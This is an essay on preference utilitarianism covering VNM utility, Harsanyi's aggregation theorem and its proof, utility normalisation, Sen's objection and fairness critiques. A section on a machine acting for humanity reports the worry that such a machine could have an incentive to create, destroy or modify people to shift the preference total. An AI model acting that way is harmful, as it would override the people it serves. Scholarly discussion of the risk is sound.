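# Preference utilitarianism and preferences about what other people want

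## Utility functions, preference utilitarianism and the two questions

Preference utilitarianism is the ethical view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total satisfaction of preferences across everyone affected. The older form of utilitarianism, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, totals happiness and suffering instead. Preference utilitarianism matters most to an agent that acts for others, such as a parent, a planning office or a machine with many users. Here, "optimiser" means any agent whose choices shape the outcome for a group of people.

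An optimiser that wants to add up preferences needs numbers for them, and the standard way of getting numbers comes from decision theory.

### Preferences between lotteries

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison in which an agent ranks one thing above another. A ranking of certain outcomes doesn't show how much better the agent thinks one is than another. Clara might rank going to a concert first, seeing a film second and staying at home last, whether she likes the film almost as much as the concert or barely more than staying at home. Her choices under risk would show the difference. The film is low on her scale if she would trade a guaranteed film for a 30% chance of the concert and a 70% chance of staying at home, and high if she would only make the trade for a 95% chance of the concert.

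So the theory works with preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A prize may itself be a lottery, under the recursive definition that abramdemski, in *VNM Theorem*, gives. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the central result in 1944. It rests on four conditions, the VNM axioms, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state in roughly this form:

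- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if she finds L at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, she finds L at least as good as N.
- Independence: if she prefers L to M, she still does after someone mixes the same chance of a third lottery into both.
- Continuity: if she prefers L to M and M to N, then a mixture of L and N with enough L in it beats M, and a mixture with enough N in it loses to M.

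An agent's preferences meet these conditions exactly when someone could assign numbers to outcomes so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. A lottery's expected number is the sum of its outcomes' numbers, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Such an assignment is a utility function. Clara needn't know hers or do any arithmetic, since the theorem is only about the pattern of her preferences.

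Not everyone accepts that a rational agent must conform to expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists four challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods with no common measure, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Goods with no common measure challenge Completeness. In an example from the encyclopedia, a person may be unable to say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

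### Building a utility function from three outcomes

We can call Clara's evening at home A, the film B and the concert C, and set U(A) = 0 and U(C) = 1. She then chooses between B for certain and a lottery that gives C with probability p and A otherwise. She takes the lottery at p = 1, where it is the concert for certain, and the film at p = 0, where the lottery is the evening at home. Raising p always makes the lottery better for her, and Continuity rules out a sudden jump, so there is exactly one value of p at which she is indifferent. If that value is 0.8, then U(B) = 0.8, because the lottery's expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

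The same method handles mixtures. Let D be dinner with friends, and suppose Clara is indifferent between D and a 0.4 chance of the concert. We can find the utility of a coin toss between the film and the dinner by replacing each with its equivalent lottery. The toss then gives her the concert with probability ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.6, so its utility is 0.6, the average of 0.8 and 0.4. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk stress that the "expected" in expected utility comes only from swapping equivalents and applying the laws of probability. The method also works for outcomes outside the 0-to-1 scale. If Clara is indifferent between a certain concert and an even chance of some better evening E or the sofa, then 1 = ½ × U(E), and U(E) = 2.

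The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. For any positive number a and any number b, the function V = aU + b represents the same preferences as U. The probabilities in a lottery sum to 1, so the expected value of V is a times the expected value of U, plus b, and whichever lottery has the higher expected U also has the higher expected V. With a = 50 and b = 10, Clara's three evenings score 10, 50 and 60. She is still indifferent between the middle evening and the lottery over the other two, since 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50.

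Squaring U, however, misrepresents some of Clara's preferences. It gives 0, 0.64 and 1, which keeps the order of the three evenings but ranks a 0.7 chance of the concert above the film, when Clara prefers the film. Only changes of the form aU + b preserve all her preferences between lotteries. Temperature scales are similar. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degree sizes, but temperature gaps that are equal on one scale are equal on the other. On every permissible scale for Clara, the film lies four fifths of the way from the sofa to the concert.

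### Why two people's numbers do not add

Suppose an optimiser must choose one of three plans for Clara and Ben. Clara's utilities for plans X, Y and Z are 0, 1 and 0.6. Ben's are 1, 0 and 0.6. Add them and the compromise Z wins, with 1.2 against 1 for each of the others. But Clara's utilities could just as well be 0, 10 and 6, since multiplying by ten changes none of her preferences. Now the totals are 1 for X, 10 for Y and 6.6 for Z, and Clara gets her favourite. Multiply Ben's numbers instead, and Ben gets his. (The constant b does no damage here, because for a fixed group it raises every plan's total equally. The trouble is all in a.)

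Gustafsson and Kowalczyk say that adding different people's goods directly is like adding lengths and masses. The optimiser needs an exchange rate between Clara's utility and Ben's, and neither utility function contains one. It could adopt a rule, for instance that everyone's worst outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1. But that rule is a further assumption, and a questionable one, because it would give someone who hardly cares which plan goes ahead as much influence as someone whose livelihood depends on it.

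Doing without an exchange rate also has a drawback. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, imagines a billionaire without empathy who walks past a homeless girl in the cold. An economist who refuses to compare the two people can recommend only changes that leave nobody worse off by their own preferences. That rules out recommending that the billionaire buy the girl a coat, because he would rather keep the money. Tomasik thinks most people want the billionaire to buy it anyway. He accepts that comparing the two people requires a value judgement, and he is willing to make it.

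### Utility, happiness and two kinds of utilitarianism

The word "utility" is easy to misread because its meaning has changed. Economists before the twentieth century largely took it to mean a quantity of pleasure and used it to explain preferences, so that a person prefers X because X gives her more pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure such a quantity accurately and that social scientists should keep to rankings. Frank Ramsey, and then von Neumann and Morgenstern, brought back numbers that conveyed more than a ranking, but they started with preferences and built the numbers to fit them.

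A utility function of this newer kind need not measure how well someone's life goes, even if well-being has a scale of its own. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with a square root. Suppose Clara's utility is the square root of her well-being. A coin toss between 100 units of well-being and none has an expected well-being of 50 but an expected utility of only 5, the same utility as 25 certain units. She would therefore choose 30 certain units over the toss, and this caution violates none of the VNM axioms. As Tomasik notes, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng has argued that utility and Bentham's happiness do coincide once one allows for the limits of what people can sense. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from the VNM theorem alone.

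Preference utilitarianism differs from hedonistic utilitarianism, which totals pleasure and pain, wherever people want something other than their own happiness. Tomasik guesses that his own selfish preferences match his selfish hedonic desires about 90% of the time. His exceptions include people who would refuse to enter a machine that produces blissful experiences, a man who would rather stay cantankerous than become cheerful, and a monk who fasts for two weeks for a higher calling. In preference utilitarianism, a preference is satisfied when the world is as the person wants it, whether or not she feels anything about it. For example, a deep ecologist may want a forest to stay untouched even when nobody is there to see it.

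Few philosophers would count every preference as it stands, because some preferences rest on false beliefs and some people want others to suffer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual solution is to exclude some preferences or to count idealised ones, meaning what a person would want if she were better informed and reasoning well. The entry adds that there seems to be no easy way to find out what these idealised preferences are.

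Tomasik illustrates the view with a universe of two inhabitants. Chris cares only about building domino towers, and Dorothy cares only about preventing them. Tomasik concludes that if Dorothy cares twice as strongly, it is best that no towers go up. This conclusion depends on how strongly each cares relative to the other, which two separate utility functions don't determine. The total for an outcome x is w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + …, where each person's utility has a weight and the weights act as exchange rates between them. John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is the best-known argument that an optimiser must rank outcomes by a sum of this form.

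### Wants as part of the outcome

Nothing so far limits what an outcome may contain. Economists often think of outcomes as bundles of goods, but most philosophers let people have preferences about any proposition, meaning anything that could be true or false. "Ben owns a bicycle" is a proposition, and so is "Ben wants to be smarter". A full description of an outcome includes people's mental states, so someone can prefer that Ben want one thing rather than another.

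Suppose Ben has a sister, Ruth, who wishes him well. She might wish that he be smarter, or that he get what he wants, or that he want to be smarter. These wishes are easy to run together, because one outcome fulfils all of them. The other outcomes pull them apart:

| What happens | Ben is smarter | Ben gets what he wants | Ben wants to be smarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to be smarter and becomes so | yes | yes | yes |
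| He wants to be smarter and stays as he is | no | no | yes |
| He wants to stay as he is but becomes smarter | yes | no | no |
| He wants to stay as he is and does | no | yes | no |

If Ruth wants Ben to get whatever he wants, she is concerned with the satisfaction of his preferences. If she wants him to want to be smarter, she is concerned with their content, meaning which preferences he has. If she simply wants him to be smarter, whether or not he wants that himself, she has a preference about his life and not about the satisfaction or content of his preferences.

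Ben may also wish that he wanted to be smarter. The right-hand column fits both this wish and Ruth's, but this one complicates the middle column because it is Ben's own. If he is content as he is but would like to be the kind of person who wants to be smarter, then staying as he is satisfies one of his preferences and frustrates another.

Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, makes a finer distinction using the example of dirty dishes. Amy may be upset because the dishes are undone, or because her husband chose not to do them. Even if he does them willingly, she may be upset because she knows he dislikes it. Ji uses "preferring a preference" only for the second complaint, in which Amy prefers that her husband behave as if he had a certain preference. The third complaint concerns his inner desire. The same distinction could apply to Ruth if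 Ben studied every night but hated it.

One uncontroversial reason to care about what people want is that wants have effects. Ji recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher Sören Halldén, in which a patient about to have brain surgery will lose the ability to tell either water from gasoline or orange juice from grape juice, and can choose which. He keeps the preference for water over gasoline because losing it could be very bad for him. An optimiser that aimed only at satisfaction could approve of his choice on those grounds. Ruth's case is harder if she would still like Ben to want to be smarter when his wanting it makes no difference to anything else.

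### Preferences about one's own preferences

Ben's wish about his own wants is a higher-order preference. The modern discussion starts with Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a first-order desire as a desire to do a certain thing and a second-order desire as a desire to have a first-order desire. Frankfurt adds a narrower notion, the second-order volition, which is wanting a certain desire to be one's will, the desire that produces action. The distinction matters because someone can want a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor might wish to feel an addict's craving in order to understand it, but have no wish to take the drug. An unwilling addict does have a second-order volition, because he craves the drug but wants some other desire to determine what he does. Frankfurt calls a creature that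 doesn't care which of its desires moves it a "wanton".

Richard Jeffrey put the idea into the language of decision theory in "Preference among Preferences", which appeared in The Journal of Philosophy (1974). His example is a heavy smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining. The same smoker would prefer to have the opposite preference. With ≻ for "preferred to", the two attitudes are:

smoke ≻ abstain

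(abstain ≻ smoke) ≻ (smoke ≻ abstain)

The lines are consistent because the upper one compares two acts and the lower one compares two states of the smoker's mind.

Tomasik thinks that an addict's wish to be free of a craving may override the craving, or at least compete strongly with it. Bruckner (2011), in *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality*, rejects the view that second-order preferences trump first-order ones, and holds that they bear only on actions that help to change or maintain first-order preferences. On that account, the smoker's second-order preference gives him a reason to join a programme for quitting, but no reason to refuse the cigarette in front of him unless smoking it would feed the habit. For most smokers it presumably would, so the two positions may differ less in practice than they seem.

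An optimiser that acts for people like Ben, Ruth and the smoker faces two questions: whether it must value outcomes by the sum of their utilities, and whether it may care which preferences they have as well as how far those preferences are satisfied. Answering one doesn't settle the other. If the optimiser adds up utilities, the total will depend partly on which preferences people have once Ruth joins the group, because her utility function does. An optimiser that instead gives priority to whoever is doing worst by their own preferences may be indifferent to what people want, so long as they get it.

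## The case for adding: Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi argued that a rational optimiser has no real alternative to adding people's utilities if it wants to respect all their preferences. If its own preferences between lotteries meet the VNM axioms, and it never goes against a preference they all share, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Nobody had properly defended adding utilities before. John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare all argued for utilitarianism, but according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk they took the summing for granted.

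Harsanyi published the theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The paper also covers a separate argument about an impartial observer, which he had sketched two years earlier (Mongin and Pivato, *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, 2018). Harsanyi thought the observer argument more informative about the nature of morality. But Mongin, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (1994), quotes him as saying that the theorem has the advantage of much weaker philosophical assumptions, which he called almost trivial.

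### What the theorem states

Take n people and a set of possible outcomes. Each person's preferences between lotteries meet the VNM axioms, and U₁, …, Uₙ are utility functions for them, on whatever scales we like. The optimiser's preferences meet the axioms too, and V is a utility function for those. One more condition ties the optimiser to the people, namely the indifference version of the Pareto principle: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the optimiser. It follows that there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every outcome x,

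V(x) = a₁U₁(x) + … + aₙUₙ(x) + b.

The a's are the weights, and the constant b makes no difference to any choice.

Pareto indifference is stronger than it looks, because it stops the optimiser from giving weight to anything that none of the people care about. Harsanyi intended this, since he wanted moral evaluation to rest on individuals alone, and not on the interests of the state as such or on impersonal cultural values.

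### The proof

Each lottery p gives a list of everyone's expected utilities, U(p) = (U₁(p), …, Uₙ(p)). With two people, the list is a point on graph paper. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so a lottery that gives p with probability t and q otherwise has the point tU(p) + (1 − t)U(q). Therefore, if two points come from lotteries, so does every point on the straight line between them.

Two lotteries with the same point give each person the same expected utility, so everyone is indifferent between them, and by Pareto indifference the optimiser must be too. The optimiser's value for a lottery therefore depends only on the point, so there is a function f such that V(p) = f(U(p)). Most of the theorem's ethical content is in this step, because it makes every other feature of the lotteries irrelevant.

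The optimiser also meets the VNM axioms, so V is linear in probabilities as well. Therefore, for any two points x and y, f(tx + (1 − t)y) = tf(x) + (1 − t)f(y). A function with this property is affine, meaning that it is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. To see why, suppose we start at a point d. Moving half as far in any direction changes f by half as much. For any two moves r and s, the midpoint between d + r and d + s is d + ½(r + s), so moving by ½(r + s) changes f by half the effect of r plus half the effect of s. The full move r + s has twice that effect, which is the effect of r plus the effect of s. Changing several people's utilities therefore changes f by the sum of the effects of the separate changes, each proportional to its size, which gives the formula.

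The conditions so far allow negative weights, because an optimiser that gave everyone a negative weight would still be indifferent whenever everyone else was. Suppose Clara prefers one lottery to another and everyone else is indifferent between them. The optimiser's values for the two lotteries differ by Clara's weight times her gain. If the optimiser must prefer the lottery she prefers, her weight must be positive.

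Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, lists how stronger versions of the Pareto principle narrow the weights:

| Condition on the optimiser | Weights that fit |
|---|---|
| Indifferent whenever everyone is indifferent | some set of weights, of any sign |
| Also finds p at least as good as q whenever everyone does | some set with none negative |
| Also prefers p if, in addition, at least one person prefers it | some set with all positive |

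### Clara, Ben and a fourth plan

The previous section gave Clara utilities of 0, 1 and 0.6 for plans X, Y and Z, and gave Ben 1, 0 and 0.6. Add an option W in which the optimiser does nothing and both of them score 0, and set V(W) = 0. Compare two lotteries:

- P gives an even chance of Z or W.
- Q gives a 0.3 chance of X, a 0.3 chance of Y and a 0.4 chance of W.

P gives Clara an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and Q gives her 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Ben's figures are the same. Both are indifferent, so the optimiser must be, which means that 0.5V(Z) = 0.3V(X) + 0.3V(Y). Multiply by two:

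V(Z) = 0.6V(Y) + 0.6V(X).

The 0.6 in front of V(Y) is Clara's utility for Z, and the 0.6 in front of V(X) is Ben's. So V(Y), the value the optimiser puts on Clara's favourite plan, is Clara's weight, and V(X) is Ben's. If the optimiser values X and Y at 1 each, Z scores 1.2 and wins. If it values Y at 2 and X at 1, Z scores 1.8, which is less than Y's 2, so Clara gets her favourite. The compromise, Z, wins as long as each weight is less than 1.5 times the other.

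Under P, Clara and Ben do equally well whatever happens, while under Q one of them may get everything and the other nothing. Someone who cares about fairness may prefer P for that reason, but the theorem rules this out.

### What the theorem leaves open

The optimiser can choose the size of the weights. It could give Clara a weight of a million and Ben a weight of one and still meet every condition. If we want utilitarianism to show equal concern for everybody, we need an argument for equal weights in addition to the theorem.

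The weights may not be unique. Suppose that the utility of Ben's sister Ruth equals Clara's plus Ben's for every outcome. An optimiser that gives all three people a weight of 1 has V = U(Clara) + U(Ben) + U(Ruth), which is 2U(Clara) + 2U(Ben). Weights of 3, 3 and −1 produce exactly the same V, so the optimiser's choices can't reveal whether Ruth's weight is positive or negative. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, use an example of this kind to show that negative weights can fit even an optimiser that meets the strongest Pareto condition.

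To exclude such cases, economists assume "independent prospects": for each person, there is some pair of lotteries where she prefers one to the other and everyone else is indifferent. Then only one set of weights fits, once we have chosen a scale for each utility function. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, say that Harsanyi tacitly assumed independent prospects in his proof.

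The theorem deals with one set of preferences at a time, so an optimiser could give Clara a weight of 1 today and a weight of 5 after her tastes changed, and satisfy the theorem's conditions on both days. The economist Amartya Sen thought a proper foundation for utilitarianism should rule this out. Mongin's version of the theorem does so by considering a rule that ranks the options for every possible set of utility functions, and requiring that the ranking of any two options depend only on people's utilities for those two. The weights then have to stay the same whatever people want.

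### People who care about other people

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem using an example in which fruit is divided between Ann and Bob, who each care only about their own share. Their proof relies on being able to combine any fruit for Ann with any fruit for Bob, which is a difficulty if Ann also cares what Bob gets. Selinger (1986), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem without selfish preferences*, proved the result without assuming that people are selfish. The proof above doesn't assume this either, since each utility function ranks whole outcomes and can depend on anything in them.

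This matters for the second question about the optimiser, whether it may care what people want. Ruth's wish about what Ben wants enters the sum like any other preference, so an optimiser that adds utilities will value his wanting to be smarter to the extent that Ruth, Ben or somebody else does.

However, the optimiser can't value Ben's having certain wants independently of people's preferences. If everyone were indifferent about which wants he had, Pareto indifference would require the optimiser to be indifferent too. An optimiser could also leave Ruth's preferences about Ben out of her utility function before adding. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it takes the utility functions as given.

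Selinger thought the theorem was of limited use as an argument for average utilitarianism or for comparing different people's utilities, at least if those ideas are to have any distinctive content. That seems right, because the theorem requires a weighted sum of utilities but leaves the weights so free that the sum need not treat people equally.

### Two arguments for equal weights

Harsanyi's impartial observer ranks plans as she would if she had an equal chance of turning out to be anyone in the group. She is also sympathetic. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, describes her as imagining herself in each person's position with that person's tastes as well as their house and income. So when she supposes that she will be Clara, she ranks the plans as Clara does.

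Under plan Z, the observer has a half chance of being Clara and a half chance of being Ben. If she meets the VNM axioms, her utility for the plan is half her utility for being Clara under it plus half her utility for being Ben under it. With n people, she weights her utility for being each person by 1/n and chooses the plan with the highest average. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* notes that Harsanyi thought this was enough to establish equal weights without an extra ethical premise that people are equal.

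The observer, who has an equal chance of being Clara or Ben, must also decide how being Clara with her favourite plan compares with being Ben with his, and their own preferences don't settle this. If the observer would much rather be a satisfied Clara than a satisfied Ben, and much rather be a frustrated Ben than a frustrated Clara, then Clara's preferences will affect the observer's average more than Ben's. Two equally impartial observers can still compare the two lives differently. The argument gives equal weights only if the observer already has a scale for comparing them.

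Hare argued for equal weights from the logic of moral language, most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He held that moral judgements are universal prescriptions, so anyone who judges that something ought to happen must accept the same prescription for every exactly similar case, including an imaginary one in which she has someone else's position and preferences. In his best-known example, a driver wants to park where a cyclist has left a bicycle. To judge that he ought to move it, the driver must be willing for somebody to move it if he were the cyclist and wanted it left there.

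Hare then claimed, more boldly, that someone who fully grasps what it is like to have the cyclist's preference will acquire an equally strong preference about what should happen to himself if he were in the cyclist's place. The driver now has both preferences, and he can settle the conflict as he would any conflict among his own wants, in favour of the stronger. If more people are involved, he takes on their preferences too, each at full strength. Nobody's preferences get extra weight, because a universal prescription can't refer to particular people.

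Critics have mostly attacked the bolder claim. A torturer may fully understand his victim's terror and still want it to continue, even for the imaginary case in which he is the victim. Hare would answer that the torturer hasn't really imagined being the victim, but this risks making the claim true by definition. Hare's argument also assumes that a rational person resolves conflicts among her own preferences by adding up their strengths, which is presumably why Gustafsson and Kowalczyk count him among those who took the summing for granted. If we accept the rest of his argument, Harsanyi's theorem could provide the missing justification for adding.

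### Setting a common scale

Equal weights have no meaning until the optimiser chooses a scale for each person. The simplest choice is the 0-to-1 rule from the previous section, known as range normalisation. Karni and Weymark derive it from an axiom about conflicts between two people. Suppose Clara prefers p to q, Ben prefers q to p, and everyone else is indifferent. The strength of Clara's preference is the difference between her utilities for p and q on the 0-to-1 scale, and likewise for Ben. If the two strengths are equal, the axiom requires the optimiser to be indifferent between p and q. Together with Harsanyi's conditions and independent prospects, the axiom implies that everyone has the same weight on this scale. In the example, the opposing preferences between X and Y both have strength 1, so the optimiser values X and Y equally and chooses Z.

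Karni and Weymark present this as a normative judgement, not as a discovery about how strongly people feel. They accept that it treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being, even if people's capacities differ.

Range normalisation also has practical problems, one of which is that people can gain by exaggerating. If Ben's utility for Y in the example were 0.1 instead of 0, the totals for X, Y and Z would be 1, 1.1 and 1.2, and Z would win. But if Clara reported that Z was worth only 0.4 to her, its total would drop to 1 and Y, which she prefers, would win. Abram Demski, whose essay Habryka (2020) reposted as *Comparing Utilities*, adds that even if people couldn't lie about their preferences, they would have an incentive to change them so that they really did find every compromise worthless.

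Another problem is that the scale depends on the list of outcomes. Suppose the list includes a holiday that Clara would like ten times as much as Y, though nobody can pay for it. Her utilities for X, Y and Z become 0, 0.1 and 0.06, so Ben gets his favourite.

The main rival is variance normalisation, which Owen Cotton-Barratt defended in 2013. It rescales each person's utilities so that their variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average, is the same for everyone. This requires a probability for each outcome, and unlikely outcomes such as a far-fetched holiday have little effect. Suppose there are ten equally likely plans. Clara wants one of them and doesn't care about the other nine, while Ben would be happy with any of five. On the range scale, each has a gap of 1 between good plans and bad ones. To equalise the variances, we divide by the standard deviation, which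 is 0.3 for Clara and 0.5 for Ben. The gap becomes about 3.3 for her and 2 for him, so she wins if the choice is between her plan and one of his. That result is debatable, because having few acceptable options isn't obviously the same as caring more.

Demski says that variance normalisation removes the incentive to misreport, provided that everyone agrees on how probable the outcomes are. That can't be true in every case. If X, Y, Z and W are equally likely and Clara knows Ben's numbers, she can still get Y by reporting 0.4 for Z. The claim may hold for someone who can't predict what the others will report. Economists continue to propose alternatives. *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021), for example, builds a different normalisation on Harsanyi's approach. Each of these methods adds its own judgement about how much each person's wants should count.

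### Must a machine that acts for humanity add?

Some people who think about how to design very capable machines draw on the theorem. In the LessWrong post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, AlexMennen applied it to Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), on which a machine would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Mennen argues that the many people who dislike the idea of such a machine adding up utilities should get used to it, because any other method can lead the machine to a choice that is worse for everyone.

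He assumes that every person and the machine satisfy the VNM axioms, that the machine prefers A to B whenever everyone does, and that there is some pair of options, C and D, for which everyone prefers C to D. These axioms imply Harsanyi's condition of Pareto indifference, which says that if everyone is indifferent between A and B, so is the machine. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B. If we mix a small chance of C into A and an equal chance of D into B, everyone prefers the mixture containing A, so the machine does too, however small the chance. But if the machine preferred B to A, it would still prefer the mixture containing B when the chance was small enough, so it can't prefer B. The same reasoning with A and B swapped shows that it can't prefer A.

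A machine that doesn't add utilities can pick a lottery that both people like less. Suppose it values each outcome at the utility of whoever does worse in it, so it values Z at 0.6 and X, Y and W at 0. If we raise the chances of X and Y in lottery Q slightly, to 0.35 each, Clara and Ben each have an expected utility of 0.35 from Q and 0.3 from P, so both prefer Q. The machine values P at 0.3 and Q at 0, so it picks P.

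A designer might patch this with a rule that the machine must follow any unanimous preferences. Mennen replies that the patched machine would no longer satisfy the VNM axioms. He also isn't worried about "utility monsters", creatures who get far more utility out of resources than anyone else, since the machine can give them a small weight. That is a fair reply, but it relies on the theorem leaving the weights open, so it can't also be an argument for treating everyone equally.

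Commenters questioned Mennen about the premises. One said that when someone dislikes a theorem's conclusion, the right response is to ask which premise they reject. The same commenter noticed that Mennen had assumed a fixed population with fixed preferences, and Mennen added this to the post. This assumption is a serious restriction for a machine that can influence what people want. Mennen says that if the machine adds up whatever preferences people have at the time, people may have an incentive to create, destroy or modify other people to make the total more favourable to themselves. The machine may have the same incentive. He prefers to count the preferences of a fixed list of people, such as those alive now.

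Demski's version doesn't need a machine, and he addresses it to anyone who is even slightly altruistic. If you prefer changes that make somebody better off and nobody worse off, and you want your choices to satisfy the VNM axioms, then you already act like a preference utilitarian who has settled on some exchange rate between people. Someone who refuses to set an exchange rate can't choose between a charity that saves a few people in Argentina and one that saves many in Brazil, even if she would rather give to either than do nothing.

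One reader objected that we can't learn anything about conflicts from approving of changes that harm nobody, because those changes involve no conflict. That's correct taken alone, but the VNM axioms also require the optimiser to treat lotteries consistently, and lotteries link the cases without conflict to the cases with it, as P and Q did for Clara and Ben. Demski accepts that each altruist might have her own weights. The argument doesn't apply to someone who doesn't care about harmless improvements to other people's lives.

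### Is VNM utility what utilitarians wanted to add?

Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that Harsanyi had justified utilitarianism, because VNM utility need not measure well-being. With the square-root utilities from the previous section, two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while a pair with 10 and 0 has about 3.2. Bentham's optimiser would be indifferent between the pairs because their total well-being is equal, but one that adds these utilities gives priority to people who are badly off. Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980) similarly concluded in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism* that, with full information about everyone's well-being, Harsanyi's premises lead to adding up some increasing function of well-being, which needn't be linear.

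Weymark made the objection more precise in 1991. The VNM axioms are about preferences, and a utility function is only one way of writing those preferences down. Suppose we replace every utility u with eᵘ, including the expected utilities of lotteries. The new numbers rank each person's lotteries in the same order. An optimiser that maximised the sum of the old utilities would make the same choices by maximising the product of the new ones, so the addition seems to come from our notation.

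Fleurbaey and Mongin take a hint from Sen's criticism that Harsanyi lacked an independent notion of welfare, and answer by introducing one. They imagine a classical utilitarian who has her own measure of welfare and ranks riskless outcomes by its total. People prefer outcomes that give them more of it, but their VNM utilities may be any increasing function of it, such as its square root. If she can extend her ranking to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's two conditions, then by his theorem a weighted sum of VNM utilities must rank riskless outcomes the same way her total does.

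If one unit of welfare moves from Ben to Clara, the total doesn't change, so the weighted sum of utilities can't change either, and Clara's weighted gain in utility must equal Ben's weighted loss. This must hold whatever levels of welfare they start from, which is possible only if utility rises with welfare in a straight line. So VNM utility and welfare agree, apart from the choice of scale, and any other optimiser that meets Harsanyi's conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare, though the weights may be unequal. The full proof also requires continuity and enough variety in people's preferences.

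How good this reply is depends on whether a classical utilitarian should want to meet the two conditions. Suppose Clara and Ben really have square-root utilities, and a utilitarian offers them either 30 units of welfare each for certain or a coin toss between 100 each and nothing. Both would take the 30. If the utilitarian maximises the expected total, she'll choose the toss, because its expected total is 100 and the certain total is 60. A different attitude to risk might fix this case, but the theorem implies that she'll break one of the conditions somewhere. Fleurbaey and Mongin regard rejecting the conditions as the important way out of their argument. So they have shown that Harsanyi's theorem is relevant to classical utilitarianism, but a utilitarian who thinks people are too cautious can still reject the conditions.

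In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves doubts that well-being was ever a precise quantity that VNM utility could fail to measure. Before decision theory, people could often tell that one life was going better than another, but "twice as much well-being" may have had no definite meaning. She compares it to calling one box twice the size of another, which could refer to the length of its sides, its surface area or its volume. On this view, Harsanyi chose one reasonable way of making utilitarianism precise, and the dispute with Sen is largely about words. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) conceded to John Broome and Mathias Risse, two other defenders of Harsanyi, that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory, but he didn't think their proposal answered the objection.

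Sen's objection has less force against a utilitarian who counts only preferences. She isn't trying to add up pleasure or any other quantity that exists independently of what people want, so there is no separate quantity that VNM utility could fail to measure. Greaves notes that if a life goes well for someone exactly when she gets what she wants, it makes no difference whether we read the theorem as about preferences or about what is better for each person.

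But the preference utilitarian does want to add up satisfaction according to how strongly people want things, and VNM utility measures strength of preference only by the risks people would take. Clara's utility of 0.8 for the film could reflect a great fondness for films or a dislike of gambling. In 1936 the mathematician Franz Alt proposed measuring strength of preference by how people rank exchanges. Clara, for example, might say whether swapping the sofa for the film would be a bigger improvement than swapping the film for the concert. If her answers conflict with her choices between lotteries, Sen's objection applies again, this time to strength of preference instead of well-being. The preference utilitarian can reply, like Karni and Weymark, that she chooses to measure strength by risk.

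## Counting everyone without adding

Harsanyi's theorem applies only if the people and the optimiser all meet the VNM axioms, everyone agrees on the probabilities, and the optimiser never overrides a unanimous preference. An optimiser that takes people's preferences as its only input can still avoid adding them up if it drops one of these conditions. Several views do this, for different reasons, and each has a drawback.

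### A fair chance of something indivisible

A hospital has one kidney, and Clara and Ben both need it. Each has a utility of 1 for getting it and 0 for going without. With equal weights, the expected total is 1 whether the hospital gives the kidney to Clara, gives it to Ben, or tosses a coin for it. An optimiser that adds utilities is therefore indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the kidney to Clara. Diamond (1967) objected to this kind of indifference in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's paper. The toss seems better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

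Diamond gives up the Independence axiom. Handing the kidney to Clara is the same as a toss that she wins on both heads and tails. A fair toss differs only on tails, when Ben gets the kidney. If the fair toss is better, Independence implies that Ben getting the kidney is better than Clara getting it. But the fair toss is also better than handing the kidney to Ben, so the same reasoning implies that Clara getting it is better, which contradicts the first conclusion.

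An optimiser that prefers the earlier lottery P to Q because P gives equal results breaks Pareto indifference. Diamond's optimiser needn't, because it wants fair chances rather than equal results. In *Randomization and Fairness Axioms and Objections*, Segal describes a theory he developed with Epstein that keeps the Pareto principle and replaces Independence with a weaker axiom. Their optimiser maximises a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, such as c + b − ¼(c − b)², where c and b are Clara's and Ben's expected utilities. With this function, the toss scores 1 and an outright gift scores ¾.

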